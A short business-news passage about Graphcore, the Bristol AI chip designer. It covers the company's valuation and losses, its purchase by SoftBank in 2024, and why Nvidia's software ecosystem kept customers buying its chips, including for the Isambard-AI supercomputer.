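Among smaller British companies, Graphcore is the most relevant to Titcomb's remark about everyone buying the same Nvidia chips, because it tried to sell an alternative. The Bristol company designed AI processors and was valued at about $2.8bn in 2020. In 2022 it lost more than $200m on revenue of $2.7m, and in July 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought it, reportedly for about $600m. Nvidia's lead was partly in software. AI developers had spent years writing code with its tools, and customers who switched chips had to rewrite or retest much of that code. The British government also chose Nvidia chips for Isambard-AI, the supercomputer it paid for in Bristol.
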